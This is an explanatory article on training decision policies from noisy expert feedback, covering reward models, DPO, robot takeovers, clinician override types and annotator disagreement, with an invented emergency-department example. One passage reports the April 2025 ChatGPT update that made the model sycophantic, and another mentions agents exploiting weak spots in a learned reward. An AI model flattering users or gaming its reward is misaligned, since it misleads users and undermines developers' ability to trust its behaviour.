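# Refining learned decision policies from noisy expert feedback

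## What does refining a policy from expert feedback involve?

A decision policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A learned policy gets its rule from data. Examples include a driving system that picks steering commands from camera images and a chatbot, where the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply. Refining such a policy from expert feedback means training it further on the judgements of people who know the work. These experts may take over the controls, rewrite an answer, override a recommendation, or say which of two options they prefer. Developers turn these responses into a training signal, adjust the policy to do better on that signal, and then decide whether to replace the old version with the new one.

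The method is appealing because experts can often recognise a good decision without being able to write down the rule behind it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) similarly notes that people often find it much easier to compare two language model answers than to write an ideal one. The survey also describes the feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next, and these problems cause most of the difficulty in the field.

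Learning a reward from comparisons became an established technique for deep reinforcement learning in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). The feedback came from contractors with no special expertise, who compared clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI's InstructGPT later brought the approach to language models at production scale (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026), and it has since become standard for such models.

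### An emergency-department policy

Suppose a hospital has a policy that advises emergency physicians, once a patient's first tests are back, whether to admit the patient to a ward, keep them under observation for some hours, or discharge them. For one type of patient, say a middle-aged adult with chest pain and inconclusive first tests, it recommends admission with probability 0.2, observation with probability 0.5 and discharge with probability 0.3. Five physicians, A to E, serve as the policy's reviewers, meaning domain experts whose judgements of its recommendations the developers use to train or test it.

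The hospital and its numbers are invented, but the task is real. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in emergency departments, covers models that predict whether a patient will go home, to a ward or to intensive care, and notes that some errors are more serious than others. According to *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, a needless admission wastes money and exposes the patient to hospital infections and loss of function, while a wrong discharge can lead to worsening disease, complications or death.

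### From judgements to a new policy

The loop starts when a patient of this type arrives and the policy recommends observation. Physician A disagrees and admits the patient. This override is a correction, meaning an expert's replacement for what the policy did or proposed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an override is also a preference pair, meaning two options for the same situation with a label marking the one a reviewer judged better. Here the label favours admission over observation. Developers can also collect pairs on purpose by showing the physicians one patient record with two possible recommendations and asking which is better.

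A pile of labelled pairs cannot yet grade a new recommendation. The usual next step is to fit a reward model, which is a model trained on reviewers' judgements to give each option a score. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(option 1 preferred to option 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

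Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two options. Equal scores mean even odds, and a score gap of 1 means a reviewer has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring option. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the reviewers' labels as probable as possible.

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that adding the same amount to the score of every option for a given case does not change the predicted preferences. So a score of 1 for admission does not by itself mean that admission is good care, and can only be interpreted relative to the scores of observation and discharge for the same patient. The labels also don't record the raters' reasons. Zhao gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how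 much the rater valued caution or brevity, so the reward model has to infer that from other pairs.

With a reward model in hand, the developers can update the policy. They keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before the update, the reference policy, and train the new version to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score that the reward model gives to the new policy's recommendations. On its own, it would push the policy towards always recommending whatever scores highest. The second part penalises change in the policy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

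*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those the reviewers judged, so its scores may mean little if the policy's outputs become very different. Without the penalty, a policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Suppose the reward model scores admission at 1 and both observation and discharge at 0, and a candidate update changes the probabilities of admission, observation and discharge from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the KL divergence is about 0.107. At β = 1, the gain of 0.2 outweighs the penalty of 0.107. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.214, slightly more than the gain, so this update is worse than no update, although a smaller shift in the same direction would still be an improvement. The patients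 and the physicians' judgements are the same in both cases, but the developers' choice of β determines how much those judgements can change the policy.

Current medical systems use this kind of penalty. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes a policy that plays the physician in diagnostic consultations. It was trained for 256 updates of 144 consultations each, with a KL penalty against a frozen policy from the previous training stage. The consultations were simulated and the reward depended on reaching the correct diagnosis, so the system provides little evidence about learning from physicians' opinions.

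Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper and which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It works because a policy's departures from its reference imply a score for each option. An option that has become more probable than it was under the reference scores higher than one that has become less probable. In the update above, the odds of admission against observation rose from 2:5 to even, a factor of 2.5. With β = 1, that amounts to a prediction that a reviewer would prefer admission to observation about 71% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit such predictions to the labels, making the largest corrections where the implied ranking is most wrong.

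Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the longer route through a reward model in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of those tasks involved expert decisions like those made in an emergency department. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, DPO has become a standard choice for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO is simpler to run than the reward-model route, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference policy, and a wrong label can distort the policy it trains just as it can distort a reward model.

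Training produces a candidate policy. Before releasing it, the hospital would want to test it on patient records that weren't used in training, and probably have physicians compare its recommendations with the old ones. Companies that run chatbots can also test on the public. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes giving a promising new model to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

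If the candidate passes, it goes into service and the loop can start again, usually with it as the new reference. Fresh feedback is valuable because the reviewers are now responding to a different policy. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the agent was still learning improved its performance and stopped it from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward.

### Three ways for an update to fail

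If the recommendations get worse after the hospital releases an update, there are three different possible causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The policy may have learned a mistaken label. At the end of a night shift, physician C misses a patient's abnormal second blood test and marks discharge as better than observation. C would withdraw the label on seeing the result. Training on that label makes discharge a little more likely for similar patients. Scattered mistakes like this do limited damage when there are many labels, and developers can allow for them. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that the person comparing two clips answers at random.

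Errors that many reviewers share are worse, because collecting more labels only reinforces them. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, imagine 50 primary care physicians, 35 of whom override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they doubt their own skill in starting it. A learner that treats each override as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, even though the overrides are bad labels for which treatment is best. The case is hypothetical, and the company has yet to report tests of the framework's predictions, but the problem could arise from ordinary clinical decisions.

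A policy can also pick up one physician's habits from labels that contain no slips at all. Physician B admits more readily than the others, has reasons for it, and would give the same answers again next month. Differences of this kind are large in practice. Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, studied the records of 2,098 physicians and about 2.1 million visits across 105 emergency departments of the US Veterans Affairs health system. Among physicians in the same department, and after adjusting for things like time of arrival, age and severity, those at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% of chest-pain patients and those at the 90th admitted 56.6%. (Observation stays counted as admissions, though the results held when the researchers counted them as discharges.)

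Sicker patients do not seem to explain the gap, since a physician's admission rate was unrelated to how ill the patients had been before the visit. Physicians who admitted more patients with chest pain also tended to admit more with shortness of breath, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rates. Patients of physicians who admitted more often were no less likely to die in the following month or year. Coussens and Ly acknowledge that admission may have benefits they could not measure, such as reassurance or less nonfatal illness, so their study does not prove that the physicians who admit more are wrong, only that qualified physicians in one department can differ this much.

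Suppose the training data hold 100 comparisons of admission with observation. B works the most shifts and supplied 60 of them, preferring admission in 48. The other four physicians supplied ten each and preferred admission in three of their ten. The labels favour admission by 60 to 40, so a reward model fitted to the pool will score admission higher. Yet four of the five physicians usually preferred observation, and an average that counted each physician equally would favour observation by 60 to 40. The basic Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who is judging. Liu and colleagues write that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, and here that gives B's preference more weight because B worked more shifts. Checking the labels with B would reveal no errors, so the hospital would have to ask physicians who had no part in the training data to find the problem.

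Finally, the update may have changed recommendations that nobody meant to change. In the worked example, the probability of discharge fell from 0.3 to 0.2. If the physicians had only compared admission with observation, none of them asked for that change, and the policy made it based on a score for discharge that the reward model had extrapolated. The same parameters usually produce the recommendations for all patients, so training on chest pain may also change what the policy recommends for abdominal pain.

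Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. The company rolled the update back, and Willison (2025) compared its account to a good engineering post-mortem on an outage. The ratings came from ordinary users, so the case is not evidence about experts in particular. But even perfectly accurate labels from well-chosen physicians would not rule out a similar unexpected change in the emergency department's policy, and more labels on chest pain would not reveal it. To find it, the hospital would have to run the old and new policies side by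 side on the patients nobody had given feedback about.

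## What does an expert's correction tell the learner?

When physician A admits a patient for whom the policy recommended observation, the hospital logs the patient, the recommendation and what A did instead. Developers can interpret this record as a demonstration, meaning that admission was the right answer and the policy should copy it. They can interpret it as a preference, meaning only that admission was better than observation, though another option might have been better still. Or they can interpret it as evidence that the policy goes wrong on patients like this one, without putting much trust in A's alternative. The choice of interpretation matters most when experts correct badly, or for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

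### Copying the correction

When a policy learns only by imitating an expert's past decisions, its mistakes can compound over many steps. A driving policy trained only on good driving has no examples of the car half off the road, so one small mistake there can lead to more. A policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with Tε = 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger to make mistakes grow only roughly in proportion to T. DAgger improved on earlier methods that also trained on expert labels for the states the learner itself visits.

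Takeovers are a convenient source of such labels because the person acts in states the policy has just reached. In a later variant called HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control, and the policy learns to copy what the supervisor does. This works well if people correct robots well, but recent evidence suggests that they often don't.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The participants were familiar with operating robots remotely, and they took over when the arm seemed to be failing or making no progress. They controlled it for about 40,000 steps in total. To grade those steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, treated it as optimal, and used it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after any given action. An action's score is that estimate divided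 by the estimate for the best action in the same situation. A score of 1 is optimal, and a score of 2 means the action doubles the time to finish.

Takeovers averaged 3.16. Demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task, averaged 1.91, and the reference policy scored 1.00 by construction. About 30% of the takeover segments left the robot further from its goal than it was when the person took over.

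The figure of 3.16 probably won't hold for other tasks. Near the goal, a few wasted steps raise the ratio sharply because the remaining distance is short, and the participants steered with a device that allowed only four kinds of movement. Some of the apparent error may also come from participants following a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. Still, takeovers were worse than demonstrations for every participant.

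Simulated experts can hide this problem. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the humans with a simulated supervisor that always succeeded, copying the supervisor was competitive with more elaborate methods, but it fell behind as the supervisor got worse. Their method, Q-OIL, mostly treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the actions taken during takeovers, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rare. With a human supervising a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL packed a bottle into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with none for a method that combined copying with trial and error. Other recent robotics methods also don't assume that corrections are good. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats interventions as mixed in quality, and *OHP-RL* (2026) uses them as reference signals for the update instead of as demonstrations.

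### Preferring the correction

Treating a correction as a preference requires less of the expert, whose action only has to be better than the one the policy would have taken. Single actions often fail to meet even this standard. In the Q-OIL data, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. For the weakest participant, a preference label on each action would be little more accurate than chance.

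Comparing longer stretches of behaviour may be safer, because a takeover can be clumsy at each moment and still lead to a better state. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, compared such stretches on a real robot arm. An operator wore a headset that displayed the policy's next second and a half of planned motion, and took control when the plan looked wrong. The policy kept producing plans during the takeover, and the researchers paired each rejected plan with what the operator did over the same period. They then trained one policy to copy the corrections and another to favour them over the rejected plans, while continuing to train both on the original demonstrations.

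With the same corrections, the preference method raised success from 40% to 68% at folding a towel and from 28% to 52% at a three-stage cooking task. On a drawer task, success rose from 36% to 40%, which is one extra success in 25 attempts. The two methods tied at 56% on picking up a banana.

Preference training's advantage over copying depended on how the operator made the corrections. Jiang and colleagues also trained on a mixture of early corrections, made with the headset preview, and later ones, made by watching the robot without the preview. Preference training then fell to between 0% and 20% on all four tasks, while copying rose to between 36% and 60%. A plausible cause is that late corrections contain a lot of recovery movement, which is better than the failure it follows but bad to favour in general. When each method is trained on the data that suits it best, copying does better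 on two of the four tasks (the banana and the drawer).

Edits to text allow a fuller comparison because each edit supports three kinds of training. Developers can train a policy to copy the final text, train it to prefer that text to the draft, or learn a reward from the amount of editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three. How well copying works depends mainly on the chance that a user edits a draft all the way to the best version. If that chance is only guaranteed to be at least a quarter, a policy that copies an unlimited number of edits may still be three quarters as far from the best policy as the original was. Preference training avoids this limit because even a half-finished edit improves on the draft, but it needs data that cover the kinds of text the new policy might write. Learning from the amount of editing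 looks best when that amount follows a simple pattern and the original policy already produces good text some of the time.

The experiments used language models as users. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences, and a "weak" user considered only some of them. The table gives the average amount of editing a draft needed after training, relative to its length, so lower is better. The columns differ in who supplied the training edits, but a strong user did all the testing.

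| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edits (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copy and prefer together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

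On summaries, copying helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO was more robust on emails, but on summaries with a strong user it did worse than no training. Its policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though the researchers trimmed the worst of the repetition before scoring. Training on both signals at once worked by far the best on summaries, but it barely helped on emails when the edits came from a weak user. The method in the last row, which keeps all the trained policies and gradually shifts towards whichever one users edit least, is the safest choice across the four settings.

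Misra and colleagues found the reward-learning method too hard to implement and did not run it, so the case for it is purely theoretical. They also did not use a human editor.

### Stretching one correction over several steps

Experts' time is expensive, so it is tempting to get more than one label from each intervention. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, do this by looking ahead. Suppose a car's policy is steering towards a parked truck. The system predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about one second, if the policy continues as it is, and shows that path to the human supervisor, who sees the collision coming and steers left.

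Ordinary preference training would record one pair, which says that steering left is better than going straight at this position. Predictive Preference Learning adds the same pair at each of the next L predicted positions, where L is the preference horizon, although the car never went there. With L = 4, the policy also learns from one intervention to steer left when the car is one to four steps closer to the truck.

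A larger L brings in more of the dangerous positions, which are the ones the policy most needs to learn about and which a good supervisor never lets the car reach. But the supervisor chose the steering angle for the car's actual position. Ten steps further on, with the bumper almost touching the truck, a gentle turn to the left may be useless and the right action may be to brake hard. The label at that position is then wrong, and the longer the horizon, the more labels of this kind there are. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap in performance between the human and the trained policy is at most of the order of

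√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error remaining after training. δ_pref measures how much the extended labels differ from what the expert would do at those positions, and it grows with L. δ_dist measures how much the positions in the data differ from those the policy visits, and it shrinks as L grows. In the driving simulator, the best value was L = 4, and success fell at longer horizons.

With a real person supervising the simulated car, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. A further test with a simulated expert compared the full method with its parts. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% when trained only to copy the expert's real interventions and 4% when trained only on the preference pairs, so the preferences were useful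 mainly as an addition to copying.

The method assumes that the expert always knows the best action and performs it accurately, but this assumption is hard to reconcile with the Q-OIL measurements. If the original correction is wrong, the method repeats the mistake L more times.

### What the timing of a takeover reveals

The timing of a takeover is also informative. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that a lack of recent progress distinguished moments of takeover from other moments, but the quality of the robot's latest action barely did. This is a reason to treat a takeover as a judgment of the past several seconds.

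Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned that idea into training data, using 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a real robot arm. Some of the preference pairs came from after the intervention, and favoured each point on the corrected path over the matching point on the robot's planned path. Others came from before it, and favoured each moment over the next, on the assumption that things were getting steadily worse. The pairs from after the intervention were best for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined the two did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on the result, so they did not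 test whether it would improve a robot's behaviour.

The timing of a takeover has already helped in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error from a reward that often arrives only when the task succeeds. If a person rescues a failing attempt, it counts as a success, and the learner credits some of that success to the actions that made the rescue necessary. To prevent this, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, built PACT, a system that looks for a drop in progress before the takeover and lowers the value of the actions in that stretch. On five tasks with a real robot and human operators, average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the human's action, so these gains don't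 measure the effect of timing alone.

An expert may also see that an action is wrong without being able to supply the right one. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained policies on corrections that give only a direction, such as "more to the left". In a simulated billiards game, these corrections sped up learning as much as good-or-bad scores did, with about a fifth as many labels. A program generated the billiards feedback, but the researchers also used human feedback to train a navigation policy, which they then ran on a real robot.

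### Why a clinician overrides

In these robot experiments, the person wanted the task done and thought the robot was doing it badly, but a physician who overrides a recommendation may see nothing wrong with it. Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides into five types, each with a different consequence for training. The examples below come from the invented emergency department.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | What to update | Example |
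|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that the record lacks | The patient information that the policy receives | The patient mentions living alone |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | The physician reads the same tests as more worrying |
| Workflow | Agrees, but cannot act on it now | Nothing; drop the case from the preference data | No observation bed is free |
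| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The description of the setting and its rules | The department requires a cardiologist's approval before discharge |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | The estimate of this clinician's capability | A new physician has never used the rapid-discharge pathway |

Only the judgement override is direct evidence about which treatment is better. If experts overrode a recommendation for observation because beds were short, a system that treats all five kinds of override alike would wrongly learn that observation is a worse treatment.

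Capability gets special treatment. Each clinician has a score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, which can change over time, and κ sets the strength of the signal:

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a positive constant β multiplies the difference between the two options' scores. With a score difference of 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.3 cuts a clinician's chance of picking the better option from 73% to 57%. Less capable clinicians have a lower β, so their choices are closer to random and should move the reward model less.

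Of the 50 primary care physicians, 35 doubt their skill in starting the heart-failure drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If a learner counts everyone equally, it scores referral ln(35/15) ≈ 0.85 higher than the drug, and the system stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, the loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out.

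This example uses the paper's capability figure of 0.2 for the 35 physicians and an assumed 0.9 for the other 15. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, each override counts 0.3 and each acceptance counts 1.0. The totals are 10.5 for referral and 15 for the drug, so the system keeps recommending the drug. But with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 38.5 and 21.75, so referral still has the higher total. The remedy works only if an experienced physician counts more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as an inexperienced one, and that ratio depends on constants the developers have to choose.

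They also have to estimate κ. Weighting reviewers by estimated reliability is common. Here, the system holds the reward model fixed while it rates each clinician by how well the model predicts their choices, then refits the model with the new weights, and repeats. This can fail badly in the case it is meant for. If the first reward model weights everyone equally, it fits the choices of the 35. The system then rates them as capable because the model predicts their choices well, and gives even less weight to the 15 who were right.

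Singh and colleagues recognise that the procedure is circular. They propose setting the initial values of κ from credentials and experience, and rejecting any reward model whose favoured actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. The second safeguard is hard to apply because patients whom doctors refer to a cardiologist may already be sicker. Errors also become harder to correct over time, because once the system stops recommending the drug, nobody can accept or override the recommendation, and the system no longer receives the evidence it would need to recommend the drug again.

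The paper claims that capability weighting prevents suppression bias but reports no validation of this, and its authors work for a company that deploys such a system. The list of override types is still useful because it makes developers ask why an override happened before they train on it.

### Inferring reasons that clinicians do not give

Clinicians rarely label their overrides, so the system has to guess the type. Singh and colleagues suggest several clues. A small change, such as a different dose of the same drug, points to context or judgement, while switching to another course of care points to protocol or capability. A clinician who repeatedly overrides the same kind of recommendation may lack the skill for it, and one who does so only for particular patients probably knows something about them. Rejecting a recommendation that most highly capable clinicians accept also suggests a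 problem of capability. The classifier should give a probability for each type, so that an uncertain case doesn't count fully as any one of them.

Comparing groups probably gives the strongest of these clues. In the paper's hypothetical figures, experienced physicians override the heart-failure drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. A lack of skill would produce this kind of steep fall with experience. If experienced physicians overrode the recommendation just as often as the others, the recommendation would be more likely to be at fault.

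These clues can mislead, though. Physician B's repeated admissions, against the majority, look like a sign of low capability even though B has reasons for them. The classifier also depends on the reward model and the capability estimates, which both depend on the classifier, and the paper says it has not established that the three will converge.

Asking clinicians why they overrode a recommendation is simpler. The paper recommends offering reasons they can select in one or two clicks, such as "patient preference" or "institutional protocol", and using some hand-labeled overrides to start training the classifier. Even these labels would contain errors, probably skewed ones, since a physician may be more willing to click "patient preference" than "not comfortable initiating".

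## How much do experts disagree, and how much of it is error?

When two of the hospital's physicians give the same patient opposite labels, one may have made a mistake, or both may be following a defensible idea of good care. Developers usually want to remove mistakes, but removing a defensible difference means choosing one physician's standards over another's. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the conflicting labels alone, so they need other evidence.

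### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues call unwanted variation in judgement "noise" and divide it into different kinds. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to medicine.

Level noise is variation in how strict or lenient reviewers are on average. Physician B's readiness to admit is an example.

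Pattern noise is variation in how reviewers respond to particular cases. Suppose physician D once sent home a young woman who was having a heart attack. D now admits young women whom the other physicians would observe, and observes some older men whom they would admit. D's overall admission rate may still be average.

Occasion noise is variation in one reviewer's judgement of the same case at different times. Physician C's slip at the end of a night shift is an example, if C would have judged the same patient differently that morning. Kahneman's group counts this as a kind of pattern noise, but separating it from D's habit is useful because the habit is stable enough for a policy to learn.

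A physician's judgement of how strongly a patient needs admission is then a sum:

judgement = average view of this patient + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's habit with such patients + effect of the occasion

Asking C again next week reduces only the last term, while adding physicians to the panel reduces the others as well. But to tell a physician's stable habit from the effect of one bad night, the hospital has to show the same physician the same case twice, which few studies do.

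Dlugos and colleagues found 14 relevant medical studies, but none discussed noise by name, so the reviewers classified the results themselves. In one study, surgeons gave opinions on the same cases at two different times. They reversed 20% to 29% of their answers on eight of the 19 test cases, and more than 40% on another. Agreement among the surgeons was above 90% on only five of the 19. On eight of nine control cases, more than 95% agreed, so the disagreement was concentrated in the harder decisions.

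Level noise is easier to measure, and it's substantial in emergency departments. Coussens and Ly estimate that the physician accounts for 9.3% of the variation in whether chest-pain patients are admitted, while the patient's triage severity score accounts for 4.4%. For abdominal pain, the physician's share is 3.0%.

### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions, includes physicians' judgements of whether a response meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Other medical projects also report plenty of disagreement. For example, three physicians reviewing data for ClinAlign were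 unanimous only 55.2% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the yes-or-no labels and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Level noise was therefore small. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Most other features predicted disagreement poorly. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and a model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

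Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate process, physicians had marked some of the conversations for the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). This is encouraging because developers can often supply missing context, but not medical knowledge that nobody has. However, these categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody tested whether adding the missing context resolved the disputes. The result for medical uncertainty may also be specific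 to the task. Physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, and they can agree that an answer handled an open question well while disagreeing about how to treat the patient.

The 2.4% figure measures only average leniency, so it doesn't show that the choice of reviewers hardly matters. Physician D, who is stricter than the others with some patients and more lenient with the rest, would contribute nothing to it. Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, there is rarely a majority to show which physician was unusual. No physician graded the same case twice either, so the remaining variation mixes stable personal habits with momentary lapses. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician applying each criterion differently, the criterion's share of the variation fell by half. This suggests that roughly 8% of the variation comes from physicians consistently interpreting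 the same words differently.

The 81.8% that Borgohain and Mariathas describe as pattern and occasion noise also includes real differences between responses. Some responses meet a criterion and others don't, and the model has no term for that difference, so it ends up in the remainder even when the graders agree. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no labels the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up about 61% of the variation in labels.

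Even the remaining disagreement may not come from differences of opinion. Suppose all 186 physicians shared the same view of every case, but each accidentally departed from it 13% of the time. Two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 22.6%, of cases, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The rate could also be the same if the physicians made no such mistakes but held different views.

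### Asking the same person again

Asking people the same question twice can separate real disagreement from error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they did so in 58.6% (17 of 29).

If each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability q, and the two choices are independent, the chance of giving the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so about one label in five would not match the person's preference. Two people with identical tastes would also disagree on 32% of pairs. These were ordinary participants choosing answers for themselves. Physicians judging patients may be more consistent, but the surgeons' reversals suggest that experts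 also contradict themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record a preference at all. One annotator in a public dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across the pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

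The researchers then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured inconsistency by comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations with panels of five, described in an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the panel came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when it came only from the less consistent half.

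The choice of annotators can clearly change the majority verdict, but it's much less clear that the filter removes the right people. It measures inconsistency across different prompts on one theme, not repeated questions, and those prompts can differ greatly in harm. Someone who gives 10 to a question about self-harm statistics and 90 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent, while someone who gives both 90 counts as consistent and also looks stricter. The filter may therefore be removing some of the more discerning annotators, which could account for part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves a reward model. The annotators weren't domain experts, but the hospital could make the same mistake by discarding physicians whose labels for chest pain vary a lot, since they may be paying the closest attention to each patient.

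Having each physician judge some cases twice would be a better test, and it's fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The hospital would probably want a longer gap, since physicians may remember a striking patient. It could then use the results in methods that estimate each reviewer's reliability. A major limitation is that a physician who misunderstands the question the same way every time will look perfectly reliable.

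### Lapses that reviewers share

Occasion noise averages out only if reviewers' lapses don't share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that they sometimes do, because people working under the same stressful conditions may start to prefer the same kinds of answer. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people affected this way, and the effect changes their chance of preferring an option by δ, the pooled preference for that option changes by f × δ.

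Suppose a fifth of the hospital's labels come from overcrowded shifts, on which every physician is 15 percentage points more likely to favour discharge over observation. The pooled preference for discharge rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels scores discharge about 0.12 higher than observation. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the policy's odds of choosing discharge over observation by e^(0.12/β), which is 1.13 for β = 1 and 3.3 for β = 0.1.

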